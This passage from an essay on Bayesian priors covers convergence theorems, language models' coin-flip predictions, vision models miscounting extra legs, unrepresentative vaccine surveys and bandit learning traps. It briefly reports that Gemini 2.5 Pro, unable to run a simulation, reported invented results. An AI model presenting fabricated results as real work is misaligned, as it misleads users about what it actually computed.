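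The objection doesn't apply to every question. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, shows that if finitely many observations can settle a question, or determine a quantity to any desired precision, an agent that rules out no finite record will reach the truth on every sequence. Belot's kind of failure appears with more complex questions such as "tails forever". For agents whose probabilities a computer could calculate, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, show that the sequences that guarantee convergence are the *algorithmically random* ones, roughly those with no computable feature that the agent's prior makes exceptional. Which sequences count as random again depends on the prior, so the flips of a fair coin are not random by the standards of the agent that allows only 0.2 and 0.75.

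The theorems are therefore a weak defence of subjective priors. They show that an agent which trusts its own prior has no reason to doubt that it will learn, but they give an outsider no reason to trust that prior. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) points out that Belot's critics mostly do not challenge his demand for open-mindedness, and describes this as a welcome step towards judging priors by what they would lead an agent to believe.

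### How long the long run is

Even where convergence to the truth is certain, the theorems put no limit on how many flips it takes. By the bias formula, an agent with a Beta prior centred on 0.5 needs $19(a+b)$ flips of the 70 per cent coin before its average estimate is within 0.01 of the truth. That is 38 flips for B, 1,900 for A, and 190 million for an agent with a Beta(5,000,000, 5,000,000) prior. The theorems apply equally to all three agents, since each prior has full support and each agent converges. For any number of flips that someone could observe, there is a prior that meets every condition of the theorems but leaves the agent's estimate almost unchanged after that many flips.

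Huttegger replies that the infinite case conveniently approximates a large finite number of observations. That is fair for A and B, but the number needed depends on the prior, which the theorems were supposed to make unimportant. Diaconis and Freedman expect the failures they found in the limit to appear in large finite samples too, at least in problems with many unknowns.

In practice, it helps to do the calculation for the amount of data the agent will actually have. Diaconis and Freedman recommend a version that doesn't require knowing the truth and should suit even a strict subjectivist. Before collecting any data, the agent imagines some results, works out the posterior each would produce, and asks whether it could accept that posterior. A could have asked what it would believe after 70 heads in 100 flips. With its Beta(50,50) prior, its estimate would be 0.60. If that seems too low,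 the prior overstates how sure A is that the coin is fair, and A can correct it before the first flip.

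## Language models predicting coin flips and counting legs

Agents A and B had exact priors because we chose them. A language model has no stated prior, but researchers can measure its predictions before giving it any data and then check how data affects them. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. After "I flipped a coin and it landed on", its probabilities for "heads" and "tails" are its prediction about the coin.

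### Reading off a starting belief

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the starting belief in heads of several small open models, including Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip and rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to add up to 1. If a model gave "heads" 0.42 and "tails" 0.18, its starting belief in heads would be 0.42/0.60, or 0.7. Every model favoured heads, some heavily. Stating the coin's actual rate of heads in the prompt made little difference to the base models, which kept giving heads about 60 to 80 per cent. Versions trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0 or 100 per cent.

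This method gives only the mean of the prior. A starting estimate of 0.7 for heads fits both Beta(7,3) and Beta(700,300), but ten tails in a row would lower the estimate to 0.35 under the first prior and only to 0.69 under the second. One has to show the model some flips to measure how strongly its prior resists new evidence.

Gupta and colleagues wrote the flips into the prompt ("heads, then on tails, then on tails") and measured the model's probabilities for the next one. The model's internal settings stay fixed, so any learning comes from the text in the prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The predictions were much closer to the coin's true chances after three flips, but still didn't match them after 100.

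To compare the models with exact Bayesian updating, they used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Besides the usual Beta update, which adds 1 to $a$ for a head or to $b$ for a tail, they tried a version that first shrinks both counts by a factor $\gamma$:

$$a\leftarrow\gamma a+[\text{heads}],\qquad b\leftarrow\gamma b+[\text{tails}]$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives exact updating for a fixed coin, and a smaller $\gamma$ gives older flips less weight. Exact updating matched the general shape of the models' predictions but not the details. The best-fitting $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma-2 to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral, and was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1.

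Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that their deviations come "primarily" from bad starting beliefs. They don't say what share of the deviations they mean, and their own fits make the second conclusion hard to accept for long sequences. With $\gamma=0.88$, $a+b$ settles at about 8.4, so the model never has more than about eight flips' worth of evidence. After 50 flips the starting belief has less than 1/500 of its original weight, so it can hardly explain the error that remains after 100. On an unchanging 70 per cent coin, a learner with this $\gamma$ would have a typical error of 0.115 even after 1,000 flips, nearly as large as B's after ten. The starting belief probably does account for most of the error in the first few predictions.

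Fading can be correct, though, because an agent that thinks the coin may change should give old flips less weight, and in this test the coin did change. The expectation that coins can change is part of the prior in de Finetti's broad sense of the word, so the same predictions could come from faulty updating or from correct updating with an unusual prior.

### Testing the updating by itself

One test of updating doesn't require knowing the prior. If the order of the flips carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. For example, B starts at 1/2 and will move to 2/3 after a head or 1/3 after a tail, which average 1/2. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabian Falck and colleagues (2024) in which language models violated this condition, including on simulated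 coin flips.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also dispute the claim that the updating is sound. They showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias, one flip per message, and compared the models' predictions with those of an agent that has B's flat prior. The predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

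A strong prior like A's could explain the first pattern. The second is harder to explain this way, because with a Beta prior the estimate always lies between the prior mean and the observed share of heads. The estimate would overshoot that share only with a different kind of prior, such as one concentrated on very lopsided coins. The smaller models also gave different predictions when they were given the same flips in a single message, which no prior about the coin alone can explain.

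But the overshooting may come partly from how the question was posed. Samanta and colleagues asked the models to predict the next flip and offered "heads" and "tails" as answers. If a coin has landed heads 75 times in 100, the best answer is "heads", so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be giving the best answer rather than overestimating the chance of heads.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, removed uncertainty about the prior by stating it in the prompt. In their main test, a model must work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and all the information needed to calculate how likely each measurement result is. The model then chooses measurements, sees the results and states its new probabilities.

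When five open models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning, the probability they gave the true class ended up at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than that of an exact Bayesian that chose its own measurements. The prompt determines the correct posterior, so a wrong posterior here is amortization error, a failure to compute Bayes' rule correctly. When three of the models could write out their reasoning first, their posteriors were nearly exact, and the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

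A harder version of the task used likelihoods that have no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed, but without a way to run one, it reported invented results. With access to Python, it wrote a real simulation and did as well as the Bayesian reference.

So by late 2026, models no longer have trouble updating when a problem states its prior and likelihoods and they are allowed to reason and run code. This doesn't show whether their quick predictions from unstated beliefs, as in the coin experiments, follow Bayes' rule. The models that Gupta, Samanta and their colleagues tested are also small or old by current standards.

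A model may not have a single starting belief to measure. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers usually contradicted one another in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemma 4 31B's answers contradicted one another in only one of 30 cases. An average over 50 separate prompts, like the one for the coin, may therefore combine several beliefs.

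### Five legs counted as four

A starting belief can also seem to outweigh data that a person would find conclusive. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models that accept pictures as well as text. They used an image generator to make pictures of 91 familiar animals with an extra leg (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals) and checked the pictures by hand. They then asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

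Vo and colleagues tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, which all scored 100 per cent on unaltered pictures of familiar things. The models averaged 2.12 per cent on pictures of animals with an extra leg, and 94 per cent of their wrong answers were the usual number of legs. Their average accuracy across all seven kinds of altered picture, which included logos, flags and game boards, was 17 per cent. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which scored 31 per cent overall but only 4.8 per cent on the animals.

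Context made errors more frequent. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent, and writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it to 13 per cent. This suggests that the models recognise a familiar subject and then answer from what they know about it.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, found the same problem in newer models. They made 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures and tested 16 models with four-option multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. In 77 per cent of the errors on altered pictures, the model chose the usual count. People scored 98.9 per cent on the normal pictures and 97.5 per cent on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on normal pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered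 ones right. These results were with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

### Did the models fail to see the leg?

The frequent answer "four" doesn't by itself show that a prior is responsible, since a model that missed the fifth leg would also count four. Some of Vo and colleagues' results are consistent with poor visual perception. The models did worse on birds, whose legs are thin, than on mammals, and worse on small car emblems than on large shoe logos.

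Pictures with a missing part are a better test than pictures with an extra one, because a model may give the usual count only because it failed to detect the extra part. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. This is good evidence for a prior, although a viewer might reasonably assume that a missing leg is hidden behind the others.

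Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision component of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The classifier distinguished five-legged from four-legged mammals with 95 per cent accuracy. The complete model scored 50 per cent, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99 per cent of the five-legged animals. The information seems to be present in the vision component's output but to have no effect on the answer.

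Two things weaken this argument. First, all the five-legged pictures had gone through an extra round of editing, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the fifth leg. Second, the classifier scored 99 per cent on plain rectangles, where no common knowledge favours four over five, while the complete model scored only 66 per cent. The model therefore loses much of what its vision component detects even without a strong prior.

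A different experiment separates the two explanations better. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini correctly labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, along with a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97 to 13 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 per cent. Once o4-mini stopped relying on what it knew about animals, it mostly miscounted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5 to 61 per cent with the same help, so its errors had come mostly from expecting the usual number.

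Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed fourteen models pictures of finished games such as tic-tac-toe and asked them to name the winner or the loser, under either the usual rules or reversed rules explained in the prompt. Their accuracy averaged 67.1 per cent with the usual rules and 52.5 per cent with the reversed ones. Errors in perception can't explain this gap, because the pictures were the same under both sets of rules. Replacing "winner" and "loser" with made-up words shrank the gap from 14.6 to 2.3 points.

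*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that showing the normal and altered pictures together often improves counting, which would be surprising if the models could not detect the difference at all. Vo and colleagues had found that the models they tested missed the change even when the two pictures were side by side.

The two explanations also depend on each other. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs and a model's visual evidence is as reliable as the 95 per cent classifier. A signal for five legs then multiplies the odds by about 20, which raises the probability of five legs to only 0.2 per cent. With that prior and such uncertain visual evidence, "four" is the correct Bayesian answer, and it will nearly always be right outside a test of this kind.

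But a Bayesian viewer would change its answer if it learned that the pictures might be altered. If this made four and five legs equally likely beforehand, the same signal would make five legs 95 per cent likely. When Alzahrani and colleagues gave the models such a warning, average accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points. The models seem to rely on prior knowledge, but they don't weigh it against the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

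### Where the starting belief came from

A model learns its starting belief for a conversation during training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) traced this process by training networks to predict sequences of balls drawn from urns. They chose the proportions of several kinds of ball at random for each urn.

A network trained on a small number of urns predicted like a Bayesian whose hypothesis class contains only those urns, while one trained on many predicted like a Bayesian who considers every possible mixture. Given a new urn, the first kind of learner never finds the right proportions, however many balls it sees. Within that sequence of draws, its mistake is a prior error. But the prior is bad because the network trained on too few urns, so at the training stage the same mistake is a data error that more urns would have prevented.

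Agents A and B show exactly how the distinction between the two errors depends on the starting point. If B sees 49 heads and 49 tails, its flat prior becomes Beta(50,50), which is A's prior. So A could be B after 98 flips of an ordinary coin, now facing the 70 per cent coin and treating it as the same one. A's slow learning is a prior error if we start counting after those 98 flips, but an error from unrepresentative data if we start before them, because the early flips came from a different coin. Once the starting point is fixed, the comparison on equal data works as before.

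Training has its own biases, so moving the starting point back doesn't turn all prior error into data error. For some numbers of urns, Wurgaft and colleagues' networks first behaved as if every mixture were possible. With more training on the same urns, they behaved as if only those urns existed. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute this partly to a preference for simple solutions, which acts as an earlier prior. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that networks trained on a large but finite number of problems could solve new ones because they departed from the best Bayesian predictor for their training problems.

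The starting point also determines which data to use in the unlimited-data test. A language model learns from what people write about coins. If people write "heads" more often than coins land heads, a 70 per cent belief in heads may predict text well but coin flips badly. More text of the same kind would then not correct the error, but including the results of actual flips in the prompt would reduce it.

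For leg counting, different training data seem to help. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to count, got 74 per cent of Vo and colleagues' extra-leg pictures right. Alam found that training a model on one version of the game rules improved its answers under that version and worsened them under the opposite one, while training on both helped more broadly. Users of a finished model have to take its prior about legs as given and can only add examples or hints, but its developers can still change the data that produced that prior.

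## A very large survey that was wrong about vaccination

Survey data, like a language model's training text, can be plentiful but unrepresentative. In spring 2021, two very large US surveys overestimated how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran one of them with Facebook, inviting a random sample of the site's active users every day. The US Census Bureau ran the other, the Household Pulse, by texting and emailing households. The news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran a much smaller survey. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

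Pollsters can rarely check their estimates against the true figure, but here the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses as state and local offices reported them. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the three surveys with this count.

| Survey | Usual size | Responses, January to May 2021 | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
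|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 4,525,633 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 606,615 | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 11,421 | 4.2 points |

The Axios–Ipsos survey's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Household Pulse's almost never did, and Delphi–Facebook's were too narrow to see on a graph. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 a simple random sample of fewer than ten adults would have been about as accurate as Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses.

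The official count also had errors. If it was off by 5 per cent, Delphi–Facebook's overestimate was between 14 and 20 points. The CDC later acknowledged that its coverage figures could be too high, and BusinessWorld's *US vaccine data gaps shows millions lack shots* describes booster shots recorded as first doses. But that problem grew mainly in the summer and autumn, and if the official count was too high in spring, the surveys were even further off.

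Part of the error came from who answered. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree in Delphi–Facebook was nearly 20 points too low, and that group had lower vaccination rates. The survey's weights corrected for age and gender but not for education or race. Education and race can't explain the whole error, because the Household Pulse corrected for both and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest that politics and rural residence may also have contributed. Neither large survey asked about political party.

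### The three factors in the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom $n$ are in the sample. For each person, let $R$ be 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be 1 if the person is vaccinated and 0 otherwise. The vaccinated share of the sample is the population average of $RY$ divided by the population average of $R$, which is $n/N$. Subtracting the true share leaves the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ divided by $n/N$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ depends only on $n/N$, so the error becomes

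$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho_{R,Y}\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma_Y$$

The first factor is the correlation between being in the sample and being vaccinated. It is positive if vaccinated people are more likely to be in the sample. The second depends on how much of the population is missing from the sample, and falls to zero when the sample includes everyone. The third is the standard deviation of the answers, which is largest, at 0.5, when half the population is vaccinated. If everyone would give the same answer, it is zero, so one respondent is enough.

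The formula follows from simple algebra and holds however people came to be in the sample, provided they answer truthfully. In a simple random sample, chance alone typically produces a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt N$ in size. This cancels the population size in the second factor, leaving the familiar typical error of about $\sigma_Y/\sqrt n$. Without random sampling, the correlation need not be that small.

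Suppose a country has 250 million adults, half of them vaccinated, and 250,000 respond to a survey. The second factor is $\sqrt{999}$, or about 31.6. If the correlation is 0.01, the error is

$$0.01\times31.6\times0.5=0.158,$$

so 65.8 per cent of the respondents are vaccinated. A random sample of ten adults has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{10}$, which is also 0.158. The 250,000 responses are therefore worth about ten random draws, and a random sample of 1,000 would have a typical error ten times smaller.

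The usual formula gives a poll of ten people a margin of error of about 31 points and the large survey a margin of 0.2 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

A correlation of 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to ruin the estimate here. Only one adult in 1,000 responds, and membership in such a small group can't correlate strongly with something that is true of half the population. The highest possible correlation is about 0.032, which would mean that every respondent was vaccinated. At a correlation of 0.01, about 1.32 in every 1,000 vaccinated adults respond, compared with 0.68 in every 1,000 others, so vaccinated people are nearly twice as likely to answer.

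If that ratio stays the same, more responses don't reduce the error. If every vaccinated adult and 52 per cent of unvaccinated adults answered, the survey would have 190 million responses and still put the vaccinated share at 65.8 per cent. The correlation would rise to about 0.56 and exactly offset the fall in the second factor.

A larger data set can still give a better average than a higher-quality one if its selection isn't much worse. Meng compares a survey that invites 1 per cent of a population and gets answers from 60 per cent of those people with administrative records covering 80 per cent of the population. The second factor is about 12.9 for the survey and 0.5 for the records, so the records give the better average unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's.

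Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, calculated the factors for the Facebook survey in the United States, its counterpart in India, Axios–Ipsos, and CVoter, an Indian telephone survey that used random sampling. The figures below are medians over several months of 2021, so the product of the factors only roughly equals the error shown.

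| Survey | Error | Correlation | $\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$ | Standard deviation | Worth in random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, US (250,000 a week) | 12.9 points | 0.0079 | 33 | 0.49 | 15 |
| Axios–Ipsos, US (1,000 a wave) | 1.0 point | below 0.0001 | 535 | 0.49 | 859 |
| Facebook, India (25,000 a week) | 38.5 points | 0.0040 | 224 | 0.47 | 2 |
| CVoter, India (2,700 a week) | 16.0 points | 0.0005 | 588 | 0.47 | 9 |

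The Indian Facebook survey had half the correlation of the American one but three times the error, because it reached a much smaller share of a much larger population. CVoter did better with about a tenth of the responses, but was still 16 points off. A small sample does not guarantee quality. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized US online polls also missed the official vaccination figure.

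### What the large survey could still measure

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Reinhart and Tibshirani, two of the Facebook survey's designers, reply to an early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to detect changes and compare places. If the bias is about the same everywhere, it largely cancels out in a comparison. They estimate that on 27 March 2021 a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did.

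Yang and colleagues found an even larger difference for changes over time. For the week-to-week change in the US vaccination rate, the Facebook survey was typically as accurate as a random sample of about 10,000, compared with 15 for the rate itself. But Bradley and colleagues object that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that vaccinated people are always 1.92 times as likely to respond, as in the example. When 5 per cent of adults are vaccinated, the survey reports 9 per cent, and when 50 per cent are vaccinated, it reports 66 per cent. It shows a rise of 57 points when the true rise is 45, although nobody's willingness to respond has changed. Reinhart and Tibshirani use a similar model to argue that the growing error in spring 2021 need not mean that the survey was getting worse. The typical error in the weekly change was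 0.7 points, but 14 weeks of such errors in the same direction add up to about ten points.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that some respondents may not have told the truth. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone claim to be vaccinated, even a perfect random sample would give the wrong answer. Bradley and colleagues worked out the correlation from the total error, so they counted any false answers as selective response. They acknowledge this, but say that their estimates of how many random draws each survey was worth remain valid.

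### Data error or prior error?

By the definitions used so far, the Facebook survey's mistake is a data error, because its data were unrepresentative and the standard analysis did not allow for that. Comparing agents with different priors on the same data supports this, provided that "prior" means only the probabilities of different vaccination rates. Suppose an agent starts with a flat prior for the vaccinated share, assumes that everyone is equally likely to respond, and sees the 250,000 responses from the example. It becomes nearly certain that the share is close to 65.8 per cent. Starting with Agent A's Beta(50,50) prior instead, whose mean happens to be exactly right here, would change the estimate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

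A different assumption about who responds would change the estimate a great deal. Let $p$ be the vaccinated share of the population, $q$ the vaccinated share of the respondents, and $r$ the number of times more likely a vaccinated person is to respond than an unvaccinated one. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=r\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With so many responses the agent knows $q$ almost exactly. It is 0.658, so the left side is 1.92. What the agent concludes about $p$ depends on what it believes about $r$:

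| Belief about $r$ | Conclusion about the vaccinated share |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 65.8 per cent, give or take 0.2 points |
| Somewhere between 1/2 and 2 | Between 49 and 79 per cent |
| Exactly 1.92 | 50 per cent, give or take 0.2 points |

The true share is 50 per cent. All three agents have the same data, so their conclusions differ only because of what they assumed beforehand. Those assumptions are part of the prior in de Finetti's broad sense, so the mistake is a prior error. The first agent's hypothesis class includes a vaccinated share of 50 per cent, but only combined with equal response rates. The agent therefore gives the true combination zero probability and becomes certain of a falsehood, like the agent that considered only 0.2 and 0.75 for a fair coin.

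The broad usage seems more informative here, because unrepresentative data mislead an agent only if it has a false belief about how the data reached it. An agent that knew $r$ could learn the vaccination rate just as well from Facebook users as from anyone else.

An agent that sees only ten random draws and has reasonable beliefs about everything else will rightly be quite uncertain, and more draws of the same kind will reduce both its error and its uncertainty. When the data are unrepresentative and the agent has the wrong belief about $r$, more responses reduce only its uncertainty. To reduce its error, the agent needs data gathered in another way or a different assumption about the data it has.

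An agent can end up assuming $r=1$ for Facebook users without meaning to, though few people would defend that assumption on reflection. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, considers an agent with thousands of unknown quantities that it has no reason to think are related. The natural prior treats them as independent, but this implies that the average of any large subset will be close to the average the agent expected in advance. Applied to a survey, such a prior makes the agent nearly certain that the 250,000 people who responded resemble the other 249,750,000, even though it has no information about how the two groups differ.

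### When the data cannot reveal the selection

The second agent in the table avoids the first one's false confidence, but it doesn't get the right answer. The true figure is near one end of its range of 49 to 79 per cent. The range would be just as wide after 2.5 million responses, because the vaccinated share of the respondents determines only the product of $r$ and the odds of being vaccinated. However many responses the agent gets, how it spreads its probability within the range depends on its prior.

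The agent can't solve this by studying the sample more closely. Everyone in it responded, so it contains no direct information about how respondents differ from everyone else. Meng adds that if the sample did reveal the correlation, the formula would give the estimate's error, which no one could know without knowing something about how the sample arose. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about judging AI systems from partly labelled data, likewise notes that the labelled cases can't confirm a model of how they were selected.

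An honest estimate of uncertainty can also be too wide to be useful. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, cites a calculation by Dominitz and Manski for a poll with a reported error of about 3 per cent. The error rose to about 49 per cent once they allowed for not knowing the views of people who didn't respond.

To narrow the range, the agent needs information about $r$ from elsewhere, such as past surveys where the true answer is known. Chooi studied a poll of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, which underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote. The same had happened in 2016, with a correlation of similar size. Correcting the 2024 state estimates with the average correlation from 2016 reduced their typical error from 13 points to 5. Chooi warns that this worked because the two elections were alike in this respect, and that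 it may work less well in future.

Selection bias can change direction over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official figures for people aged 18 to 59. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, but most of the later ones overestimated it, by up to 17.8 percentage points. An agent that had learned from the early surveys to adjust estimates upward would have made most of the later estimates worse.

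Random sampling avoids the need to guess $r$, because researchers choose whom to invite and can make sure that the choice doesn't depend on vaccination. But people still decide whether to answer. About half of those invited did so in both the Axios–Ipsos survey and CVoter, yet Axios–Ipsos was typically one point off and CVoter was typically 16 points off.

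## Early bad luck that stops an agent from sampling again

The vaccination surveys had enough responses, but the responses were skewed. An agent can also start with unbiased data and then stop getting any, because what it observes depends on what it does.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that the familiar option succeeds 45 per cent of the time. The new option succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but the agent doesn't know this and starts with the same flat prior, Beta(1,1), that Agent B had for the coin. It can learn about the new option only by trying it. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the agent takes the option with the higher estimated success rate.

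The agent's estimate for the new option is $(S+1)/(n+2)$ after $S$ successes in $n$ tries. It starts at 1/2, so the agent tries the new option first. If that try fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent goes back to the familiar option. From then on it gets no data about the new one, so the estimate stays at 1/3.

| Results before the agent gives up | Final estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
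| One failure | 1/3 | 0.300 |
| Success, failure, failure | 2/5 | 0.063 |
| Two successes and three failures (two possible orders) | 3/7 | 0.026 |
| Three successes and four failures (five possible orders) | 4/9 | 0.014 |
| Anything longer | below 0.45 | 0.008 |

About 41 per cent of such agents abandon the better option for good, and the first two rows account for more than a third of all such agents. Each agent that abandons the better option then loses a payoff of 0.25 per round on average.

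If the payoff rates of new options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the flat prior is exactly right and the mistake is entirely data error. With a more optimistic prior such as Beta(3,1), the agent would have kept sampling after the first failure, because its estimate would still have been 3/5, but it would also waste more tries on bad options.

The result of the unlimited-data test depends on how the agent gets its data. If someone made the agent watch the new option a thousand times, its mistake would almost certainly disappear. But a thousand more rounds of its own choices would give it no more data about that option. The theorems about priors washing out assume that relevant data keep arriving whatever the agent believes, but here the data stop because the agent's belief keeps it from trying the option.

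Later experience can't reveal the agent's mistake either, because the familiar option keeps yielding a reward 45 per cent of the time, as the agent predicted. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) uses the same idea to prove that an agent can get permanently stuck on an option the paper calls a decoy. Early results mislead the agent about the other options, and the decoy then yields about the reward the agent expects.

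### A correct prior is no protection

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves a general result for agents that always take the option with the higher estimated payoff. Both options may be unknown, and their true payoff rates are drawn from the agent's own prior, so the prior is correct. If the prior mean of the first option exceeds that of the second by $\Delta$, then with probability at least $\Delta$ the agent never tries the second option. With prior means of 0.6 and 0.5, that probability is at least 0.1.

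To prove this, let $Z$ be the agent's current estimate of the first option's payoff rate minus the second's. A Bayesian's current estimate equals the average of its possible later estimates, so $Z$ must still average $\Delta$ when the agent first chooses the second option, or at the end if it never does. Whenever the agent does choose it, $Z$ is zero or less, so the runs in which it never does must contribute at least $\Delta$ to the average. Since $Z$ cannot be greater than 1, the total probability of those runs must be at least $\Delta$.

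Not trying the second option is a mistake only when that option is better. Banihashem and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the prior, agents make this mistake often enough for the average total loss to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

When two options have similar average payoffs, free data at the start reduces the risk of never choosing the better one slowly at best. Suppose an agent without a prior compares average payoffs after getting $N$ free samples of each option. If the gap between the options is small compared with $1/\sqrt N$, the probability that the agent never chooses the better one is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt N$. Reducing this lower bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. If the gap is large compared with $1/\sqrt N$, the free samples usually show which option is better.

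### The hot stove effect

Now suppose the new option pays off only 20 per cent of the time. If the first try succeeds, the agent's estimate rises to 2/3, which is much too high. The agent then tries again, and failures soon bring the estimate down. The agent is certain to give up eventually, on average after about 1.7 tries. It corrects an overestimate because it keeps sampling, but an underestimate stops it from collecting the data it would need to correct the error.

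Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and would never again sit even on a cold one. They use it to explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. Repeating whatever has worked can produce the same behaviour as a cautious temperament, which is the usual explanation.

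In the bandit example, the agent would never leave the new option if it paid exactly 0.7 every time. If the option instead pays 1 with probability 0.7, the average payoff is the same, but 41 per cent of agents leave. An observer would conclude that many of them dislike risk, although they all care only about the average payoff.

Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, applies the idea to first impressions. People tend to avoid someone who made a bad impression on them, so bad impressions last longer than good ones. A bad impression is more likely to change when people have to keep meeting. This could explain why people think better of their own group than of outsiders, even if they judge both groups by the same standards.

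Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that when a learner estimates an option's value by averaging its results, taking fewer samples after a bad start makes the estimate too low on average, even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, but most of them are too pessimistic.

Suppose many agents each receive a different coin, with chances of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all of them start with the correct, flat prior. Each agent flips once. Those that see tails stop, with an estimate of 1/3 for the chance of heads, and those that see heads keep flipping until they know their coin's bias. Half the agents therefore end at 1/3, and a quarter of the other half learn that their coin favours tails. This leaves 62.5 per cent of the agents with an estimate below one half, although only 50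 per cent of the coins favour tails. The average estimate is still one half, because most of the low estimates are only moderately low, while many of the high ones are far above one half. Even if every agent knew all of this in advance, none would have a reason to change its estimate.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is suggestive. Denrell's overview page, *Hot Stove Effect*, cites a study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that executives who had earlier worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. The hot stove effect predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that a bankruptcy makes people more fearful. A study by Fetchenhauer and Dunning fits the hot stove effect more closely. It found that people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and anyone who therefore never trusts strangers has no chance to learn that the estimate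 was too low.

### Learning traps without bad luck

An experiment can test whether a mistake goes away when people are given the missing data. Rich and Gureckis (2018) ran such a test in *The limits of learning*, their study of *learning traps*, stable false beliefs that survive extensive experience. Participants repeatedly decided whether to open a package (Becker Friedman Institute slides, 2025). Opening a blue, square package lost them one point, opening any other package earned one point, and leaving a package closed earned nothing.

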